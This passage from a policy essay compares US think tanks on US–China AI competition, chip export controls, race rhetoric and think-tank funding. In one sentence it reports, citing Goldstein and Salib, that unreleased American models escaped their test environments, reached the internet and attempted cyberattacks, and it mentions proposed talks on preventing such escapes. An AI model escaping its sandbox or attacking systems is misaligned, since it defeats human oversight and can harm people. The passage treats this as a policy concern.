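Sheehan has developed this idea into "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own sake, whatever the other did, and the two would compare methods for testing models and detecting dangerous abilities. He would, for example, share a technique that made a rival's model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026), his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer suggests that the two governments discuss how to stop models escaping from test environments, without revealing the methods they use to provoke unsafe behaviour. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think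 tank, wanted the talks planned for September to go further and cover the pace of AI development.

Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander agree with McGuire that Washington should not trade chips for promises about safety, and all of them want talks with China. They disagree about whether safety depends on Washington first widening its lead. Sheehan admits that his approach may be insufficient if the technology becomes dangerous enough, and he would then look for something stronger.

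### What happens while Washington waits

The dangers of AI may arrive before China gives up the AI race. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) reports that unreleased American models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development.

McGuire himself wrote that the hacking capability of AI models was doubling every four months. At that rate, if it took two years to persuade Beijing, that capability would double six times, to 64 times its starting level. The Soviet Union accepted the INF Treaty about forty years into the Cold War.

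McGuire rejects waiting for a catastrophe to shock Beijing into cooperating, because that would make American security depend on a disaster. His own plan has a similar weakness, since a disaster could happen while the pressure is still building. It could also happen in an American laboratory, where a lead over China would be no protection.

A longer lead could leave more time for safety, because a company two years ahead can spend six months on testing and still be ahead. But the companies would have to use the time that way, and their closest rivals are mostly other American companies. Maximum pressure, as McGuire describes it, targets China and does not slow the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government could restrict chip sales to China and still require American companies to test their models. Putting the lead first harms safety mainly when officials treat it as a reason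 to delay such requirements.

Pressure might also speed up China's progress. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that the chip controls have pushed China to build its own supply chain and have blocked progress on international safety rules. He also fears that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their most advanced chips. If he is right, McGuire's policy would be most dangerous when it was succeeding, because China might attack instead of negotiating if it felt hopelessly behind.

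The claim about China's supply chain is more doubtful. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's expected output of its newest AI chips at 750,000 a year, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. McGuire makes a similar point about Kimi K3, a powerful model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. The White House said that Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand, and even people who download it need specialised chips to run it, almost all of which come from American firms. China may be working harder to replace American chips, but it has not yet succeeded.

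The bigger problem for McGuire is that pressure may not produce a concession. He hopes Beijing will follow the Soviet example, but he reports that leading Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions in arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Goldstein and Salib also favour pressure, which they call "throttling", but they think Beijing will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They would use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

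Chinese officials also have good reason to wait a year or two before conceding anything, because US policy may change. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how President Trump scrapped Biden's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 with a 25 percent tariff, while Congress pushed for tighter controls.

Some American hawks think McGuire is too hopeful about any deal. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) claims China strongly prefers AI arms control because it intends to cheat. McGuire also expects cheating, but says China is deeply sceptical of arms control.

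### Race talk and regulation

Other critics object to the talk of a race itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, has called the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length arguing that many who promote the story gain from it through investments and looser regulation, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Pascal and Hwang's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019) made the same complaint before ChatGPT was released.

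The Transformer article, whose author wrote a longer paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives many examples of companies using the argument. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times and cited the need to beat China as a reason to relax copyright rules. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

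Politicians use the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice".

These examples show that companies and politicians often use China as an argument against regulation, but not how often the argument decides the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The Biden and Trump administrations also used the race with China to justify opposite policies, with Biden's restricting chip sales and Trump's expanding some of them. One reply to Cruz is China's own experience. Sheehan describes its AI regulations as the most extensive in the world and says they did not dramatically slow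 innovation.

The evidence on cooperation is also mixed. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, heard a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complain that the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things harder for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. They may well have lost some arguments as a result. But the rhetoric did not make talks impossible, since the two governments agreed less than a year later to hold talks on AI.

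Few of these critics name CFR. Triolo says that zero-sum thinking has taken hold at "most think tanks", but he singles out only the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The Transformer article discusses CSET and RAND. MacCarthy and Schonander name McGuire, but describe him as a former Biden official and never mention CFR.

MacCarthy and Schonander also make McGuire sound more eager for a quick deal than he is. They cite him as wanting the new dialogue to aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI, but the words they quote come from a sentence in which he says Beijing is far less likely to accept such agreements than it was to accept the nuclear statement.

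The criticism of talk of an AI race applies fairly well to CFR's 2025 task force, which defined winning in AI without asking whether anyone could control the winning models. It applies less well to McGuire, who does not use China as an argument against regulating American companies. None of these critics shows that an official dropped a safety rule because of something CFR published.

### The case for selling chips to China

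Nvidia and its allies attack the chip controls from the other side. The company, which makes most of the affected chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argued that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own chips if they can buy American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

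Nvidia has an obvious financial interest here, but the argument deserves an answer. It also accepts AI leadership as the goal. Sacks and McGuire both value China's dependence on American chips, but Sacks would preserve it by selling, whereas McGuire would use it now, while cutting off the supply still hurts. China's refusal of the H200, which Graylin discussed on CFR's podcast, suggests that Beijing will avoid depending on American chips if it can. That strengthens McGuire's case on this point.

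Connor Martin, a visiting fellow at CFR who works on national security, replied to Lutnick and Nvidia in *The U.S.-China AI Race Is About Much More than Nvidia* (2026). He called the chip sales to China a "geostrategic and moral error". House Republicans had found that the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Martin welcomed a November rule that restricts China's access to AI chips in other countries, and urged the administration to consider revoking some approvals for direct sales. He doubted the tougher policy would last, because Lutnick still ran the export controls.

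Martin then asked why it should matter whether Chinese models become better and more widely used than American ones. He answered with the case of Joshua Wong, the Hong Kong democracy activist, whom a court had sentenced on 5 November to ten more years in prison under the territory's National Security Law. Martin sees the danger in the kind of government that would gain from leading in AI.

This is a good reason to prefer American leadership, and it is missing from arguments about market share. It supports chip controls less directly, since the authorities in Hong Kong could jail Wong without a frontier model. It also concerns what a government might do with AI that works as intended, not the danger of a model that escapes its operators' control.

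## How CFR compares with CSET, CNAS and Brookings

Other American think tanks study AI and China, and their work makes it easier to judge CFR's emphasis on leadership. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University specialises in how new technologies affect security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) concentrates on defence and foreign policy. The Brookings Institution publishes on most areas of public policy. None of the three has anything like CFR's elected membership or magazine.

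| | CFR | CSET | CNAS | Brookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1921 | 2019 | 2007 | 1916 |
| Audience | Officials, executives and its own members | Officials and congressional staff | Defence and security officials | Officials, scholars and the general public |
| Kind of work | Essays, task forces, private meetings | Reports based on large data sets | Detailed policy proposals | Research, commentary, dialogues with foreign experts |
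| Money | Members, companies, large private gifts | Mostly one philanthropy | Philanthropies and defence contractors, among others | Foundations, individuals, companies, foreign governments |
| China | Task force wants a lead; fellows disagree | Measures what China is doing | One report prefers a lead to unlikely cooperation | Fellows doubt that there is a single race |
| Safety | Mostly individual fellows and LEAD AI | Accidents, testing and standards | Government preparation for AI disasters | Talks with Chinese experts on misuse and loss of control |
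| Best evidence of influence | Briefings in Congress, followed by similar bills | Alumni in the White House before the 2022 chip controls | A paid report on missile-technology rules that its funder circulated | Unofficial talks with Chinese experts since 2019 |

### CSET and the 2022 chip controls

CSET opened in early 2019 and within a few years had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Its researchers collect large amounts of data to answer fairly narrow questions. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), for example, Ryan Fedasiuk and his colleagues went through 343 contracts for AI equipment to find out what the Chinese military was buying. CFR's writers more often argue from history or their own time in office. CSET says that reports from the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Brookings and CNAS have cited its research, so some of its influence probably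 passes through other institutions.

CSET's researchers have also treated AI accidents as a security problem since the center's early years. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner asked the US government to share information about accidents, pay for safety research and improve its ability to test AI systems. CFR's 2025 task force proposed none of these. A 2024 Hewlett Foundation grant page, *Georgetown University*, lists international cooperation on AI among the subjects CSET will explore, alongside geopolitical competition and military uses.

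CSET has the best-documented connection to a major AI policy. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced controls that stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. It names Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, CSET's first director.

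Matheny was well placed to affect the policy. According to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech National Security and China* (2024), he held three White House posts at once, including coordinator for technology at the National Security Council (NSC) and deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Saif Khan, who had also worked at CSET, became a director on the NSC staff in April 2021.

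The order of events makes this a stronger case than any CFR can offer. These officials worked at CSET before they entered government and the controls appeared, whereas Gina Raimondo and Chris McGuire joined CFR after working on the chip controls.

The overlap in staff doesn't show that CSET's research persuaded anyone. Matheny had also worked at the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and which called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. He might have pressed for controls in office even if he had never worked at CSET. He also left to run the RAND Corporation about three months before the administration announced the controls. CSET may have contributed by bringing together a small group of like-minded experts before a sympathetic administration hired them. CSET says that it prepares its staff for positions in government.

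### Rivalry and safety at CNAS

Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, both former Pentagon officials, founded CNAS in 2007. Like CFR, it takes no institutional positions, and two of its recent reports give quite different advice about the dangers of AI.

Bill Drexel argues in *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, April 2025) that AI will change how countries fight, how much power governments have over their citizens, how people use genetic engineering, and how likely catastrophes are. He thinks the United States and China ought to cooperate on all of these but probably won't, because Beijing is too intransigent. If the two countries were nearly equal in AI, he would expect "a race to the bottom in norms". He therefore wants the United States to extend its lead in computing power, data, talent and institutions as far as it can.

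McGuire would use a large lead to bargain with China, whereas Drexel mainly wants one so that the United States can set standards without waiting for China. Drexel's fear of parity is hard to reconcile with McGuire's Cold War examples, most of which were treaties between rough equals.

Drexel takes catastrophes seriously and wants Washington to keep working on international norms for military AI and for AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and to pursue diplomacy on AI safety "more discreetly". But he wants American officials, when speaking abroad, to talk less about risks and more about what AI can do for people, because he worries that a cautious message will push developing countries towards Chinese AI, which he considers more prone to disaster. He also proposes a fund, shared with other democracies, equal to 15 percent of what China spends each year on technology for authoritarian control.

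Seven months later, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers asked how the US government should prepare for dangerous AI at home. They also want the US to lead in AI, but argue that one serious accident could destroy public support for it, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. They therefore call risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it".

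Egan and colleagues want the government to be able to detect new dangers, change policy quickly and respond to accidents. They propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, lead the government's work on AI risks and get enough money to do it. Congress would protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. Officials would prepare to make safety tests and information sharing mandatory in case voluntary arrangements fail. The government would also hold regular exercises with companies and discuss emergency responses with other countries, "including adversaries".

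CFR's task force published its own plan for leading in AI in the same month. Both reports cite the same figure for private investment in American AI. The task force used it to justify concentrating on supply chains, while Egan and colleagues used it to show how far companies had outgrown the government's ability to understand them. Their report is good evidence that a policy plan can aim for AI leadership and still include safety. But it has a weakness in presenting safety as a means of staying ahead. If an official came to think that a particular precaution would make the United States lose its lead, the report would offer little reason to keep the precaution.

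The two CNAS reports conflict less than they seem to, because Drexel writes mainly about foreign policy and Egan and colleagues mainly about domestic preparation. A government could test models at home while advertising their benefits abroad. Doing both would be harder after an accident, when foreign buyers would want to know what American officials had known.

CNAS's influence on AI policy is hard to trace to particular decisions, and its access to the Pentagon may be shrinking. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* reports that in 2026 the Defense Department announced limits on its institutional ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS.

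### Brookings and the "race"

The Brookings Institution's China specialists are more sceptical of the idea of an AI race. In the June 2026 podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, put the question to Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman. Chan answered that the idea "flattens everything and oversimplifies the dynamic". He had already argued in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing in other areas, and he made the same argument to Congress the following month.

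Edelman, the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, thinks Americans mostly use the idea of an AI race to justify policies after the fact. But he said the idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where he sees a political and economic need to compete.

Neither Chan nor Edelman gives up on competition. Edelman compares AI with 5G mobile networks, for which the United States ended up relying on foreign hardware. He says companies tell him privately that they dislike running Chinese open models but will do so because the models cost about 5 percent as much as American ones. If price matters that much, Drexel's plan to talk less about risks may do little to win customers. Edelman thinks the most important question is which country can spread AI through its economy and use it in a few critical military applications. He is still measuring the United States against China, so some of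 the Brookings Institution's work also fits the national-security framing, although it defines success differently from CFR's task force.

Chan noted in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and that the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power and AGI were all that mattered. He believes the chip controls are slowing Chinese labs in the short run.

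Brookings differs most from CFR in its long-running talks on AI with Chinese experts. Since October 2019 it has held 14 rounds with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). More than 40 people attended the latest round, in Munich in February. CISS (2026) reports that they worked on what each side means by "loss of control", how to rank the risks of AI, and misuse by groups such as terrorists. Agreeing on terms matters because two governments can hardly promise to prevent a loss of control if they mean different things by it.

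Diplomats call such meetings Track II dialogues, because the participants are experts and former officials who cannot commit their governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman explained that they are useful because officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion, and experts can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability also makes a dialogue's influence almost impossible to prove, since a government that adopts an idea has no reason to say where it came from.

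In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, and Brookings's unofficial talks with Tsinghua may have helped prepare for them. Edelman said only that he hoped the dialogue had contributed better ideas. Good unofficial talks evidently don't guarantee good official ones, since Hass called the official talks of 2024 "shambolic" even though Brookings and Tsinghua had by then been meeting for more than four years.

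### Who pays

A common criticism of think tanks is that their research serves their funders. CFR is open to this criticism because companies pay for access to its experts. More than a hundred companies belong to its corporate programme, at annual rates of $50,000, $75,000, or $100,000 and more. Even at the lowest rate, their fees would total at least $5 million a year. That is about 5% of CFR's 2023 revenue, which was $107 million according to *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the Quincy Institute's study of think tank funding. The real share could be much higher, since the top level has no upper limit and CFR does not publish exact amounts.

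A company that pays $50,000 gets a one-hour briefing from a CFR fellow "aligned with company priorities". One that pays $100,000 gets four briefings and may bring a client to one of them. It also gets seats at dinners with CFR's board and discounted advertising in *Foreign Affairs*. CFR tells companies that 65 percent of their dues are tax-deductible. Under US tax law, donors can generally deduct only the amount that exceeds the value of the benefits they receive, so CFR seems to value the benefits at about a third of the dues.

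Some companies connected to CFR have a direct interest in AI policy. Lockheed Martin, whose chief executive co-chaired the economic security task force, needs chips and circuit boards for its weapons, and the task force recommended spending billions of dollars to secure the supply of both. Ruth Porat, the president of Google and its parent company Alphabet, is on CFR's board. Google and Nvidia hosted an AI "boot camp" in Silicon Valley for CFR's major donors. LEAD AI helps to organise the corporate programme's dinners for executives who oversee AI.

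These connections don't seem to determine what CFR's fellows write. McGuire wants to stop China from buying Nvidia's AI chips altogether, and Connor Martin called the sales a moral error. Hosting an event is also not the same as giving money, and Nvidia may have no financial tie to CFR. Companies could have a subtler effect by making their own concerns familiar. A fellow who regularly briefs companies on their priorities will hear a lot about tariffs and supply chains, and perhaps little about AI that escapes human control.

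CFR says that corporate dues help it remain independent and are unrestricted, so companies cannot reserve them for a particular project. This makes it harder to buy a particular report, though a company that dislikes CFR's work can still stop paying. CFR also takes no institutional positions, which prevents a donor from buying its endorsement of a policy, but not from influencing which subjects it studies.

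CFR also depends much less on companies than its list of corporate members might suggest. In the 2026 fiscal year it secured more than $80 million in major new gifts, including $50 million from Sue and Edgar Wachenheim's foundation for a centre on peace and security. Hartley Rogers gave $10 million for work on geoeconomics, the task forces and outreach to Congress. Gifts like these may affect CFR's agenda more than a company's annual dues do, because they determine which parts of the institution grow.

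Funding for LEAD AI is small by comparison. The Packard Foundation's *Council on Foreign Relations* (2026) records a one-year, $150,000 grant for LEAD AI's work on the ethics of AI in war and surveillance.

### Safety money at CSET and CNAS

CSET and CNAS get much larger sums from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which lists potential risks from advanced AI among its main concerns. Open Philanthropy announced its support for CSET when the centre opened, and Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the amount as $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy later added $42 million, which brought CSET's total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million.

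In July 2022, Open Philanthropy also recommended $5.1 million for CNAS's work on AI (Good Ventures, *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, 2022). Good Ventures lists a later grant of $8.3 million over three years. Spread evenly, that would be about $2.8 million a year, or a fifth of CNAS's 2024 revenue. Founders Pledge, a separate charity, paid for the report by Egan and colleagues.

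These grants probably help explain why CSET and CNAS have staff who study AI accidents and dangerous models. CSET says its funding lets researchers choose important topics without worrying about short-term deadlines. That is an advantage over relying on a series of small grants, but it also leaves CSET heavily dependent on one donor.

Coefficient Giving has its own ties to the AI industry. Transformer, which also gets most of its money from the philanthropy, reports that it once gave OpenAI $30 million and that its founder joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Anthropic supports strict chip controls. Someone who suspects that Lockheed has too much influence on CFR could reasonably ask whether people who share Anthropic's view of China have too much influence on CSET. But safety funding doesn't guarantee a particular conclusion. CNAS had been receiving it for almost three years when it published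 Drexel's advice to talk less about risks.

### What the funding data can show

The Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it calls an overly militarised foreign policy, has compiled the most detailed public data on think tank donors, covering fifty American think tanks from 2019 to 2023. By its count, CNAS received $6.6 million from large defence contractors, more than any other think tank except the Atlantic Council. Brookings received $17.1 million from foreign governments, also second to the Atlantic Council. In 2023, it also took just under $4 million from nine anonymous sources. Brookings lets foundations and individuals give anonymously, but not companies or governments.

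The Quincy Institute's data leave out much of the funding that matters for AI. The institute counted only money from foreign governments, the US government and about a hundred Pentagon contractors, which excludes gifts from most technology companies and all private foundations. When a think tank reported a donation as a range, the institute used the lowest figure. It rates CNAS's disclosure above CFR's, partly because CFR groups its corporate donors into only three broad levels. It also warns that its figures don't show that donations changed anyone's views, since donors often look for researchers who already agree with them.

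Interviews are better evidence of how money affects research. The Quincy Institute cites a study by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who interviewed dozens of current and former think tank staff and grant managers. Some admitted to censoring themselves, and one grant manager said that a very disloyal recipient knows it might lose its funding. The study was about nuclear weapons, but AI researchers who need their grants renewed face a similar pressure.

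The clearest example from the four institutions is a private report that the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 to write in 2016. The report was about joining an international agreement that limits trade in missile technology. That agreement had hindered the country's efforts to buy armed drones. Flournoy, then CNAS's chief executive, sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The ambassador later praised the report and sent it to senior officials at home. In 2020, four years after the payment, the United States announced plans to sell the country armed drones, but the emails do not show that the report affected the decision.
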